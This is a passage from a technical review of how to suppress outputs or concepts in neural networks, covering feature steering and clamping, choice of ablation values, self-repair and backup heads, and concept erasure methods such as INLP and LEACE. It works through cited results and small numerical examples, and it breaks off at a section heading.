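Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen give a clear counterexample from Gemma-2-2B. One feature was most active where the model explained that it was an AI and compared itself with humans. Suppressing it at a strength of 200 reduced the share of replies with a disclaimer from 97% to 61%. But the share in which the model spoke as "we" rose from 6% to 100%, in text that was otherwise as fluent and varied as before. Counting only disclaimers would have shown a partial success and missed the change in voice. In the Qwen model, disclaimers became rarer whether the researchers turned the corresponding feature far down or far up. They don't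 know how common such cases are. A search through 50 Qwen features found no further clear example, but strong steering degraded that model's text too much to settle the question.

An operator who chooses features by their labels can also miss some that they would want to clamp. In *CRISP*, Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025) selected features for hazardous biology by their activity and then looked up the features' labels in a public database. One had a label about flowers and another about financial crises, but the first was also active on text about viral replication, and the second on text about poisoning and terrorism. The features may mix several concepts, or the labels may be incomplete.

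Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) looked for unintended effects in a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers steered 29 features related to social bias and politics, again by adding a constant. The model kept most of its accuracy on general knowledge at strengths between −5 and 5, but accuracy dropped sharply beyond that range. Even within this range, steering had side effects. Raising a feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 increased measured gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%. Steering a feature for anti-abortion views changed the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while steering a feature specifically about immigration changed it by 3.9%.

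Some of this may reflect real connections between opinions in the training text, in which case even a perfect feature would show it. Two features, one for neutrality and one for multiple perspectives, did lower bias scores in all nine categories tested, with little loss of accuracy. Still, Anthropic concluded that feature steering might not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* reports a similar problem. Steering against stereotypes worked as intended in models without fine-tuning, but in fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs.

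### Prompting and fine-tuning

An operator can also tell the model what to do. Besides detection, Wu and colleagues tested how well different methods get Gemma models to include a given concept in their replies. Another language model judged whether each reply contained the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The combined score ran from 0 to 2.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
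| Prompting | 0.894 |
| Best fine-tuning method | 0.741 |
| Adding the difference between average activations | 0.239 |
| Adding an SAE feature's direction | 0.165 |

Picking the SAE feature with labelled examples made it a much better detector but slightly lowered its steering score, to 0.157. A feature that detects a concept well does not necessarily steer the model well. Wu and colleagues add that the poor result partly reflects the labels, which tend to describe single words and miss more abstract ideas. *Mind the coherence gap*, which compares a commercial feature-steering tool with prompting, also found that steered text tended to lose coherence.

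These scores measure how well a method adds a concept, though, which is a different task from keeping one out. A user may be able to talk the model out of following an instruction to avoid a subject, and the benchmark doesn't test that. There is also at least one favourable result for suppression. Wu and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and colleagues in which SAEs offered the best available trade-off for stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns, in its code. That target is narrow and easy to recognise, unlike hazardous biology, which overlaps with ordinary biology.

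CRISP uses SAE features in a different way, as a guide for fine-tuning. Ashuach and colleagues first pick features that are more active on the unwanted subject than on harmless text from the same field. They then train a small set of added weights so that these features become less active on the unwanted subject, while the model's activations on harmless text stay close to the original. Unlike Farrell and colleagues, they did test neighbouring knowledge, with school and college biology questions. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

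| Method | Hazardous biology | Ordinary biology | General knowledge | Fluency (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3% | 76.8% | 61.2% | 1.24 |
| RMU | 34.5% | 67.8% | 59.5% | 0.56 |
| CRISP | 30.9% | 74.1% | 60.3% | 0.77 |

CRISP removed slightly more hazardous knowledge than RMU and preserved far more ordinary biology knowledge, but the fluency score for the model's writing on biological topics still fell by more than a third. CRISP's lead was smaller in cybersecurity. On Gemma-2-2B, its combined score for forgetting, retention and fluency was below that of the unaltered model, which had little knowledge of the hazardous material to begin with.

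These results suggest that SAE features can identify what to suppress more precisely than RMU does. They also suggest that some of the trouble with clamping comes from forcing features to a constant when the rest of the network hasn't been trained to adjust, but this is a guess, because Ashuach and colleagues didn't compare CRISP with clamping at run time. The training also loses an advantage of clamping, which an operator can apply to one request and lift for the next. However, the change stays in the weights, so someone who downloads the model can't remove it just by deleting a few lines of code, though Ashuach and colleagues don't claim that the knowledge is completely gone.

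## What value should be used, and how does the rest of the network react?

No single value is best for every network. Zero did less harm than the average in one set of image classifiers, while the average or the most common value usually did less harm in language models. The later layers compute with whatever value is chosen. They may perform badly because they never received such activations in training, which makes the frozen unit look more important than it was. They may also partly compensate for the unit's missing contribution, which makes it look less important.

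### Six candidates

Suppose a hidden unit in the digit classifier detects closed loops. Its activation is 10 on the 40% of images that contain a loop and 0 on the rest. Depending on what we assume, we could freeze the unit at its average of 4, its most common value of 0, or its value on another image chosen at random, which is 10 two times in five.

| Frozen value | What it assumes | When the assumption fails |
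|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero means "no information" | Zero is itself evidence, such as "no loop" |
| Average | The average is neutral | The unit is usually high or low and almost never in between |
| Value from another input | Any value that occurs naturally is safe | The value carries information about the other input |
| Most common value | The unit has a resting value and leaves it only when it detects something | The unit has several common values |
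| Strongly negative value | Reversing a unit's influence works better than removing it | Later layers can't handle values so far outside the usual range |
| Optimal constant | The constant that does least harm is the closest to "no information" | The inputs used to find it differ from those that matter |

Freezing the loop unit at 0 gives the later layers the correct value for an image of a 1 but false evidence for an image of a 6. Freezing it at 4 gives them a value that no image ever produced. If the value comes from another image, an image of a 1 gets a full loop reading 40% of the time. Researchers usually draw a new value for each input, a method called resample ablation, so the activation is fixed only within a single run.

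Five of the six values are meant to take the unit out of the calculation. The exception is the strongly negative value, as in the clamps on biology features.

### Zero or the average?

Morcos and colleagues froze more and more feature maps in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, either at zero or at the average activation for each position in the map. Freezing at the average did significantly more damage, so they used zero in all their other experiments.

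They expected the most harm from a value that the unit rarely takes, but they didn't say why the average was worse than zero. One possible reason is that their networks used ReLU, so many units often output zero, while a map filled with small positive averages may be unlike anything a photograph produces. If so, the result may not carry over to other kinds of unit.

Later work on transformers, the architecture behind most language models, points the other way. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, proposed freezing each neuron at its most common value. They sort a neuron's activations into narrow bins and use the middle of the fullest one. To compare methods, they froze randomly chosen neurons in the attention layers, which move information between tokens or between parts of an image. These are the accuracies with half of those neurons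 frozen:

| Frozen value | OPT 1.3B (text) | Mistral 7B (text) | RoBERTa (text) | ViT (images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No freeze | 55.1% | 60.1% | 73.0% | 80.3% |
| Most common | 44.5% | 51.3% | 52.6% | 47.7% |
| Average | 42.4% | 49.7% | 51.1% | 48.7% |
| Zero | 41.8% | 48.0% | 48.7% | 48.7% |
| From a random input (best version) | 29.9% | 27.0% | 24.8% | 39.3% |

The first three methods give similar results because most of these neurons vary symmetrically around zero, so their average and most common value are both close to zero. The differences for the image model were not statistically significant. In RoBERTa, the order changed once 90% of the neurons were frozen: freezing them at zero kept 11.2% accuracy, while freezing them at their most common value kept 6.4%.

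The replacement activations behind the poor result for random inputs were taken from random characters, random tokens, machine-generated text or random pixels. Activations from ordinary sentences and photographs might have done less harm.

### The constant that does least harm

Instead of guessing a neutral value, we can search for the one that changes the network's output least. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define it as

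a* = argminₐ Eₓ[L(fₐ(x), f(x))].

Here f(x) is the original output for input x, fₐ(x) is the output with the component frozen at a, and L measures how far apart the two are. E averages over the chosen inputs. If the component is a whole attention head, a is a list of numbers.

No method that ignores the input can do less harm on average than the best constant. If someone draws the frozen value at random, the expected loss is an average of the losses from the possible constants, so it can't be lower than the loss from the best one. This applies to resampling from other inputs, as well as to freezing at zero or at the average value.

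If the rest of the network computes the linear function wh + b from an activation h, and L is the squared difference, the expected loss is w²E[(a − h)²]. The best constant a is then the average of h. Real networks are not linear, and there is no general formula for a*. Li and Janson start from the average and adjust it by gradient descent. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of interpreting networks, uses the same procedure for up to 1,000 steps, stopping early if the loss on separate examples stops improving.

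Li and Janson tested the method on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using the indirect object identification (IOI) task, in which the model should complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". They froze one attention head or one MLP block (a stack of neurons) at a time. For the median component, using the optimal constant caused only 11.1% as much loss as using zero, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as using the average.

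They also compared these methods with a replacement designed by hand for this task, which takes the component's value from the same sentence with different names and so keeps most of the context consistent. The optimal constant ranked the components by importance in nearly the same order as the hand-designed method, with a rank correlation of 0.907. The correlation was 0.825 for the average and 0.590 for zero.

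To suppress the answer 6, it makes more sense to optimise the constant on images of the other nine digits, which limits the side effects, and then check separately whether the network still recognises sixes. A constant optimised on images of sixes would preserve the answer 6 as well as any constant could. The check is needed because the constant that disrupts the other digits least may still leave many sixes recognisable.

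### Did the unit matter, or did the freeze break something?

Li and Janson divide the harm from freezing an activation into two parts. Deletion is the loss of information the activation carried, and spoofing is the effect of false information the replacement adds. A spoofed value can make the network treat one input like another, or it can combine with the remaining activations into a pattern that no training input produced.

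Suppose one unit in the digit classifier detects any closed loop and another detects a loop in the lower half of the image. The second is never active without the first. If we freeze the first at zero and show the network a 6, the next layer receives "no loop anywhere" together with "loop in the lower half". Training never penalised a bad response to that combination, so the output could be almost anything.

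A large drop in performance after freezing a unit doesn't prove that the unit was important. Suppose freezing it at zero raises the loss by 0.9, while freezing it at the best constant raises the loss by 0.1. Both constants remove all the information the activation carried about the input, so losing that information accounts for at most 0.1 of the increase. The other 0.8 comes from the choice of zero. Even the 0.1 may include some spoofing, where the constant affects later layers as if it were real information about the input, because there may be no neutral value.

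Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put this on a numerical scale. They asked language models whether statements were true or false, and paired each statement with one of the opposite kind that was otherwise identical. For a frozen value v, the "dose" is

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ,

where m is the midpoint between the activations on the two statements and Δ is the partner's activation minus the original's. At λ = 1 the activation is unchanged, at 0 it favours neither answer, and at −1 it has the partner's value.

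Suppose a neuron reads 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, and we measure its evidence from the midpoint, 4. Freezing it at zero gives the true statement a dose of −2, which reverses and doubles the evidence, so the statement now looks more false than its partner originally did. The false statement gets a dose of +2, which doubles the evidence that it is false. The freeze was meant to remove the neuron's evidence, but it pushes both statements toward "false".

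The average has a similar problem with individual pairs. If another pair has readings of 5.25 and 4.75, freezing at 4 gives the true statement a dose of −4, because the two readings are so close that even a modest shift produces a large dose. With zero, the average or resampling, the data determine the dose, so it varies between inputs.

The difference between deletion and breakage can matter even to someone who only wants the unwanted class to disappear, because breakage is unlikely to affect only that class. The distorted pictures from diffusion models are probably an example.

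### Direct and total effects

A freeze can also have less effect than expected, because later parts of the network respond to it. To understand why, we need to separate the direct effect of the freeze from the effect of that response.

In a transformer, each attention head and MLP block adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. After the last layer, a normalisation step rescales the total and a set of weights turns it into logits. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, use these definitions:

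- The direct effect of a freeze is the change in the output when every other part keeps the value it had before the freeze.
- The total effect is the change when all the later parts recompute their values from the altered input.

An ordinary freeze produces the total effect. Self-repair is the difference between the two:

self-repair = total effect − direct effect.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) give the example of a head that contributes 0.5 to the logit of the correct token. If removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

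A normalisation step alone can increase the remaining activations when one is frozen at zero. Suppose a layer holds the activations (3, 4) and the next step rescales them to length one. Their length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the result is (0.6, 0.8). Freezing the second activation at zero changes the layer to (3, 0), which has length 3, so the result becomes (1.0, 0). The first entry rises from 0.6 to 1.0, although the unit behind it still computes 3.

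If both entries have a weight of 5 to the logit for 6, that logit was 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7 before the freeze. If the scale stayed at its old value, the freeze would lower the logit to 3, a direct effect of −4. With the new scale, the logit falls only to 5, a total effect of −2. The change in scale recovers half of the loss, even though no other unit compensates for the frozen one.

### Backup heads

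The best-known case of self-repair comes from the IOI task in GPT-2 small. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues identified attention heads, called name movers, that help write the correct name to the output. When they removed these heads, other heads took over much of that function.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured this again, using the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the competing one as the score. Removing the three main name movers lowered the score only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

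To test whether the backups' response was keeping the score up, they removed the name movers and froze the eight backups at their original outputs for each sentence. The score fell by a further 0.57, only about half of the 1.11 that the backups had added. If the two figures are on the same scale, other parts of the network also made up for some of the loss.

Backups are hard to find in advance, because removing one from the intact network changes little. The pairs of units that Meyes and colleagues removed from a digit classifier posed the same problem. To find backups, Gong and colleagues removed each head twice, once with the name movers present and once without them, and ranked the heads by how much the effect grew. This ranking placed a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact network.

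The response was also specific to the name movers. When Gong and colleagues took out other sets of three heads whose removal did about as much damage, the same ranking method no longer found the backups.

### The Hydra effect and ordinary text

McGrath and colleagues looked for self-repair in a larger model, Chinchilla 7B. They used 1,209 prompts that test factual recall, such as asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced one layer's output at a time with its output on a different prompt, using 15 such prompts, and measured how every other layer's direct effect on the model's preferred token changed.

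In their main example, removing the attention in layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute much more, while most other attention layers barely changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. In middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the combined responses restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Some of this compensation came from parts of the network that normally lower the preferred token's logit. Late MLP blocks often do this, and they lower it less once the attention layer that promoted the token is gone. In a simple example from Rushing and Nanda, an early component adds x to a logit and a later one adds −0.7x in response, so the net effect is 0.3x. If we remove the first component, the second one's contribution also drops to zero. The logit therefore falls by 0.3x instead of x, and the 0.7x difference is the amount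 repaired.

Both of these studies used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda removed single attention heads from Pythia-1B while it processed a million tokens of its own training data, and repeated the test on other models. They found self-repair after removing many of the heads in later layers, including heads in the last layer. Pythia-1B has no attention or MLP blocks after these, so only the final rescaling could have caused the self-repair there.

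Its contribution follows a simple formula. If S is the scaling factor before the freeze and S′ the factor after it, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × direct effect.

With an original logit of 10, a direct effect of −0.5 and a ratio of 1.02, the change is 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. The 2% rescaling offsets 0.19 of the lost 0.5 because it applies to the whole logit. In one head of a smaller Pythia model, the ratio was above 1 for 91% of the tokens examined with resampling, 99% with the average and 100% with zero. Setting the activation to zero shrinks the residual stream most reliably, so Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding it.

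They estimate that rescaling made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat this figure as rough, partly because they had to limit each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 to avoid extreme values.

### Does anything actually switch on?

Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensating parts are already at work in the intact network, and that a freeze only makes them visible. On this view, the word "backup" is misleading because it suggests a part that stays idle until another fails.

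They tested this with their true-or-false task in four models of seven to nine billion parameters. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers changed these neurons' activations by measured doses and recorded the contribution E of later directions to the verdict. For 68 of the 81 directions they examined, it followed a straight line reasonably well:

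E(λ) = own + γλ.

Here "own" is the contribution at a dose of zero and γ is the slope. A negative slope means that the direction opposes the main neurons' signal. For example, a direction with own = 1 and γ = −3 contributes −2 in the intact network (λ = 1), +1 when the signal is removed (λ = 0), and +4 when the signal is reversed (λ = −1). The same rule gives all three values, so no separate mechanism has switched on. Of the 68 directions, 52 had negative slopes.

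Lines fitted to the contributions at three doses also predicted those at two doses in between, with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. If a part had stayed idle until the signal fell below some threshold, the response should have shown a bend. But Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't rule out other smooth curves.

They also found that seven of the ten IOI heads they could test in GPT-2 small followed the same rule, all with negative slopes. This fits a finding by Gong and colleagues that the backups' response grew as more of the name movers were removed. "Backup" may still fairly describe what these heads do after a freeze, even if they are already active before it.

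Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation Ahmad and colleagues examined, compared with Rushing and Nanda's 30%. These figures may not conflict. Ahmad and colleagues mostly replaced one natural value with another, which doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream. Their evidence also comes from a single task with a one-word answer.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that neighbouring layers oppose each other on ordinary text too. They measured the cosine similarity between what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The average was about −0.2 in five of seven model families, so each layer partly undid what the previous one had added.

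Patrawala and colleagues then changed how much of a layer's output reached the next layer. Doubling it made the next layer oppose it more strongly. Removing it could turn the similarity positive, meaning that the next layer supplied some of what was missing. They caution that such extreme changes put the model in states it never reaches in normal use, and that the positive similarity may have a separate cause.

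### Dropout and spare copies

Dropout is a training method that switches off a random share of units at each step. A network that depends on one unit for an answer will often fail during such training, so training favours keeping the same information in several places. Morcos and colleagues trained digit classifiers with 10%, 20% or 30% dropout. Freezing units at zero then barely reduced training accuracy until the frozen share exceeded the dropout share. Beyond that point, networks that had memorised random labels lost accuracy much faster than those trained on correct ones.

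Redundant units can preserve an answer without any self-repair. Suppose two units each add 3 to the logit for class 6, and the highest rival logit is 2. If we freeze one so that it adds nothing, the other still adds 3, and class 6 stays ahead by 3 to 2. With self-repair, the other unit's contribution would rise, perhaps from 3 to 5. Both redundancy and self-repair make the class harder to suppress, but only self-repair makes the total effect of freezing smaller than the direct effect.

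Dropout was an early explanation for backup heads, but it can't fully explain them, because Chinchilla 7B also compensates and was trained without dropout. Patrawala and colleagues found no systematic opposition between neighbouring layers in GPT-2 and Phi, which they tentatively link to dropout in those models' designs. But GPT-2 does have backup heads, so the two kinds of compensation probably have different origins.

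Rushing and Nanda suggest that many layers work by improving a provisional answer. If an early head normally supplies a name, later heads don't have to add it. If someone removes that head, the name is still missing when later heads run, and one of them may supply it. As evidence, they found that the backup heads began to move names when given the input that the main name movers normally receive. But the network didn't seem to compensate at all for the loss of some kinds of head, including those that attend to the previous token.

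### Why repair is partial and uneven

Compensation is rarely complete. In Chinchilla 7B, it made up for less than the full direct effect, on average, in every layer after the thirteenth. A later head may replace only part of the missing head's effect. A neuron that had been opposing the answer can restore at most the amount it was subtracting, unless it reverses and starts to support the answer.

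The repair also varies a lot from one token to the next. For the same head in Pythia-410M, Rushing and Nanda found tokens with almost no repair and others where the correct token's logit rose after the head was removed. The neurons that do the repair also change. For one head in Pythia-160M, they listed the ten last-layer neurons that repaired the most on each token, and no neuron made the list on more than 16% of tokens. Freezing a fixed set of compensating neurons along with the target would therefore miss many cases, and a freeze that suppresses an output on most test prompts may hardly affect it on others.

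## Does the network still hold what it no longer outputs?

Usually it does. Stopping an output takes much less than removing the information behind it, and the best available proof of removal covers only readers that combine activations linearly. Suppose a digit classifier no longer answers 6. Someone might conclude any of these:

- The output is absent: the network never answers 6.
- The information is absent from a layer: nobody could use that layer's activations to tell sixes from other digits.
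- No part of the network can use the information, even if some trace of it remains.

A layer can hold information about the image without later layers using it or the network outputting the matching answer. Masking the output stops the network from answering 6 but leaves every hidden layer unchanged. Freezing a whole hidden layer at the values it had for one particular 6 removes all information about the current image from that layer, yet the network then answers 6 every time. A layer can also hold information that later layers don't use.

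To find out what a layer holds, researchers usually train a probe, a small separate classifier that predicts the class from the layer's activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is there, but a failure does not rule it out, because a different kind of probe might still succeed.

### Hiding a class from every linear probe

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP trains a linear probe to predict the unwanted property, removes the directions the probe used, and trains a new probe on what is left, repeating until no new probe does better than always guessing the most common class. Each round is a directional ablation, and one round is rarely enough because several directions can each partly predict the same property.

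One test of INLP used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. At first, a linear probe could separate male-associated from female-associated words with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds of INLP, its accuracy was 49.3%, but a small network with one hidden layer still classified 85.0% of the words correctly.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, found the exact condition for hiding a class from linear probes. For activations h and any set of classes, these two statements are equivalent:

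1. The average of h is the same for every class.
2. No linear predictor b + Wh has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss.

With a convex loss, such as the cross-entropy that most classifiers train on, predictions that vary around an average have at least as high an average loss as predicting that average every time. A linear predictor's average prediction over the images of one class equals its prediction at the class's average activations, so replacing all its predictions for that class with that one can't raise the loss. If every class has the same average activations, the replacement is the same for every image, so no linear predictor can beat the best constant guess. Conversely, if the averages differ, tilting the best constant guess slightly along the difference lowers the cross-entropy.

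Suppose a layer has two units and sees equal numbers of sixes and zeros:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sixes | 6 | 5 on three quarters of the images, 1 on the rest |
| Zeros | 2 | 4 |

Unit 2 averages 4 on both digits, so the averages differ only on unit 1. If we freeze unit 1 at its overall average of 4, both digits average (4, 4), and by the theorem no linear predictor can beat a constant guess.

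In a real layer, the difference between classes usually involves many correlated units. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, handles this with the formula

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ),

where μ is the average of h. Here W is a different matrix from the one in the theorem. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, without correlations. P picks out the directions along which the class averages still differ, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. With two classes, the effect is to freeze one weighted combination of units at its average. LEACE also adjusts correlated units, so that the average squared change to the layer is as small as the condition allows.

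### Why other readers can still find it

The theorem doesn't stop the next layer from recovering the class. In the example, unit 2 still reads 4 on every zero and never on a six. Two ReLU units could compute

ReLU(h₂ − 4) + ReLU(4 − h₂),

which is 0 for every zero and either 1 or 3 for every six. This separates the digits perfectly.

A linear score can still be informative. If we label an image a six whenever unit 2 exceeds 4.5, we get every zero and three quarters of the sixes right, for an accuracy of 87.5%. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns average loss rather than accuracy. The score is slightly too high on most sixes and far too low on the rest, and these differences cancel out.

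*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) raises the same issue for AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen example with the property scores higher than one without it, with ties counted as half. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5, but unit 2 in our example has 0.75. Ravfogel and colleagues also note that a property can be hidden across a whole dataset but readable within part of it. For instance, gender might be unreadable across all professions but readable among nurses.

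In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022), a multiclass classifier trained on activations from which a concept has been erased can also reveal much of that concept through its predictions, and in some cases all of it. The softmax function is nonlinear, so a second classifier that takes the first one's probabilities as input is no longer a linear function of the original activations.

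Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical edit can hide a class from all nonlinear classifiers without destroying other useful information, unless we know in detail how the data were generated. A network could in principle hold information about the class in a form as hard to read as an encrypted message.

### Does the network use what a probe finds?

A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed removing a property and checking whether the network gets worse at its task. They tested BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context, and used INLP to remove grammatical properties from its last hidden layer.

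Removing anything from a layer may do some harm, so the experiment included two controls. The first removed the same number of random directions. If this did as much damage as removing the property, the experiment gave no evidence that the network used the property. The second gave the network the correct grammatical labels and retrained its output layer. If performance did not recover, the removal had destroyed something besides the property.

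A linear probe on BERT's last layer could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the more common answer. Removing this information from the layer left BERT's own accuracy at 94.2%, slightly above the original 94.0%. BERT's accuracy therefore didn't seem to depend on having the information in the last layer, though an earlier layer might have used it.

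The random control later revealed a problem with INLP. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the tests. BERT could see the words it had to predict, so its accuracy started at 94.1%.

| Property and method | Directions removed | Accuracy after removing the property | Accuracy after removing random directions |
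|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role, INLP | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Grammatical role, LEACE | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Detailed part of speech, INLP | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Detailed part of speech, LEACE | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Broad part of speech, INLP | 240 | 73.0% | 90.2% |
| Broad part of speech, LEACE | 12 | 90.2% | 94.0% |

In two of the three tests, INLP did less damage than random removal, so it gave no evidence that BERT used those properties. LEACE passed the control in all three, but its effect was much smaller. Removing broad part of speech lowered accuracy by 21 points with INLP and only 4 with LEACE. Most of the damage in the INLP test probably came from removing other information.

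In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) had similarly found that one projection based on class averages was enough to stop linear probes from detecting gender. INLP's later rounds had about the same effect as random projections.

### Information that comes back in later layers

Erasing a property from one layer doesn't keep it out of later layers. In the version of their test in which BERT could see the words, Elazar and colleagues removed information about broad part of speech from one layer at a time and trained new probes on the layers after it. The probes lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy when the information was removed from one of the first seven layers, but 17 to 46 points when it was removed from a later one.

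In the two-unit example, freezing unit 1 makes the averages equal, but the next layer can turn the remaining difference on unit 2 into one that a linear probe can detect. Unit 2 still carries some of the information, so, unlike in self-repair, no unit has to compensate for a missing contribution.

Belrose and colleagues respond with concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE to every layer. They work in order from the first layer because each edit changes the activations that later layers receive. After erasing the property at one layer, they run the altered activations through to the next and fit a new erasure there. They scrubbed part of speech from seven language models and then measured each model's text prediction error in bits per byte. For the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA, the error rose from 0.69 to 1.73, while removing random directions left it at 0.69.

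This is good evidence that language models rely on part of speech, but part of speech affects almost every word. A single digit or subject that someone might want to block is a narrower target, and Belrose and colleagues say the method still needs testing on much narrower concepts.

### Influencing a behaviour and being necessary for it

If freezing an activation changes an answer, the activation influences that answer, but it is necessary for the answer only if the network can't give it while the activation stays frozen. As *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* argues, changing a behaviour by clamping features doesn't show that the behaviour depends on those features alone.

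An experiment can also miss real causes, because when several causes are each enough to produce an effect, removing one may change nothing (Mueller, 2024, *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*). Even a successful ablation shows only that a feature was necessary under the tested conditions, since another feature might compensate on different inputs (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, give an example of features that influence an output without being necessary for it. They studied SAE features that respond to a single word and its variants, and set each to zero. This significantly lowered the word's logit in 178 of the 208 combinations of model, autoencoder and layer. But with the LlamaScope family of autoencoders, the word returned to within twice its original rank in 96% to 98% of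 cases. For example, a word that had been the fifth most likely would return to tenth or better.

Features from two other families of autoencoders were harder to replace. So whether a feature looks necessary depends partly on how the autoencoder was trained, even for features this simple.

### Training an output to stay silent

Training can also stop a network from producing an output, by changing its weights instead of freezing its activations. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied what remains after such training in a network small enough to trace completely. Their autoencoder compresses 16 input numbers into four hidden activations, then approximates all 16 with ReLU outputs. Each input number is a feature, which is absent (zero) nine times out of ten and otherwise lies between 0.2 and 1.

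Each feature adds to the hidden layer along its own direction. Samanta and colleagues chose the directions for two features, A and B, and varied the cosine between them from 0 (perpendicular) to −1 (opposite). At −1, A and B share an axis, and together they contribute only the difference between their values. An input with A at 0.3 and no B then produces the same hidden activations as one with A at 0.6 and B at 0.3.

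When features A and B point in exactly opposite directions, freezing their shared axis removes both. If the directions are not quite opposite, a linear edit can remove B and leave A intact, but it must amplify some other activations. At a cosine of −0.99, the activation it amplifies most grows at least sevenfold.

After training the network to reproduce its inputs, Samanta and colleagues added a penalty on the square of B's output and trained it for another 5,000 steps. At first they kept the encoder fixed, so only the weights and biases after the hidden layer could change. These are the averages for 30 networks with A and B in opposite directions:

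| Change | How well B's output detects B (AUROC) | Error on A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.853 | 0.0203 |
| Removing B's direction | 0.499 | 0.0457 |
| LEACE | 0.502 | 0.0440 |
| Training B's output down | 0.504 | 0.0203 |

Training suppressed B as thoroughly as the two edits to the hidden layer did, and it didn't harm A. But because the encoder was fixed, the hidden layer necessarily held as much information about B as before. In most cases, training had only pushed B's score below zero, which ReLU outputs as zero. For example, if the score is −0.3 when B is present and −0.9 when it is absent, the output is zero both times. Adding 0.5 to the bias raises the output to 0.2 when B is present and leaves it at zero when B is absent.

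Restoring B's old bias partly recovered the network's ability to detect B. Across 100 networks, AUROC rose from 0.505 to 0.815. At a threshold that gave false alarms on about 1% of inputs without B, the restored output detected 35.5% of inputs with B. The recovery relied on a bias saved before the suppression.

The size of B's output alone does not show whether the information about B has been recovered or lost. Samanta and colleagues also tried replacing B's negative scores with their absolute values. The output grew, but it responded more strongly to A alone than to B alone, and AUROC fell to 0.159. With GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, suppression made B's output about twenty times smaller but left its AUROC almost unchanged at 0.851.

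When the encoder could also train, however, the length of B's direction fell from 0.2 to 0.0023, restoring the bias no longer helped (AUROC 0.501), and a linear probe of the hidden layer did barely better than chance. A more flexible probe, built from decision trees, still scored 0.722, compared with 0.931 before suppression. The hidden layer therefore still held some information about B, but adding a little random noise to the layer reduced the probe's score to 0.502.

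B's direction shrank mainly because of training on the other outputs, not because of the penalty on B. When Samanta and colleagues trained only the other 15 outputs, with no loss on B's output, B's direction still shrank to 0.0025. When they set B to zero in every training input, its direction didn't shrink. B carries no information about the other features in this network, so its contribution to the shared hidden layer only interferes with them, and training removes the interference. In real data, where related concepts help to predict each other, the same training might preserve the unwanted concept.

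Suppression training and freezing leave the network in different states. Freezing B's direction overwrites the hidden layer's activation along that direction, including any part that belongs to A, but only while the freeze lasts. Training with a fixed encoder leaves the hidden layer as it was and changes only its mapping to the output. If the encoder is trained too, the hidden layer also changes, and restoring the original network requires a saved copy or more training.

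## Can training make a network easier to control by freezing?

Training can give a class or concept a known location inside a network, so that freezing the activations there removes the concept with little damage elsewhere. The cleanest results come from very small networks. In a language model with 0.7 billion parameters, switching off the chosen neurons at first hurt performance more on ordinary text than on text about the unwanted subject. Most of these methods also require someone to choose the concept before training starts.

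Ordinary training only rewards correct outputs, and a digit classifier that uses the same units for sixes, eights and nines may do better than one that uses separate units for each. Anyone who wants to block only sixes by freezing units has to add something to the training that affects which units the network uses for them.

### Rewarding selective units

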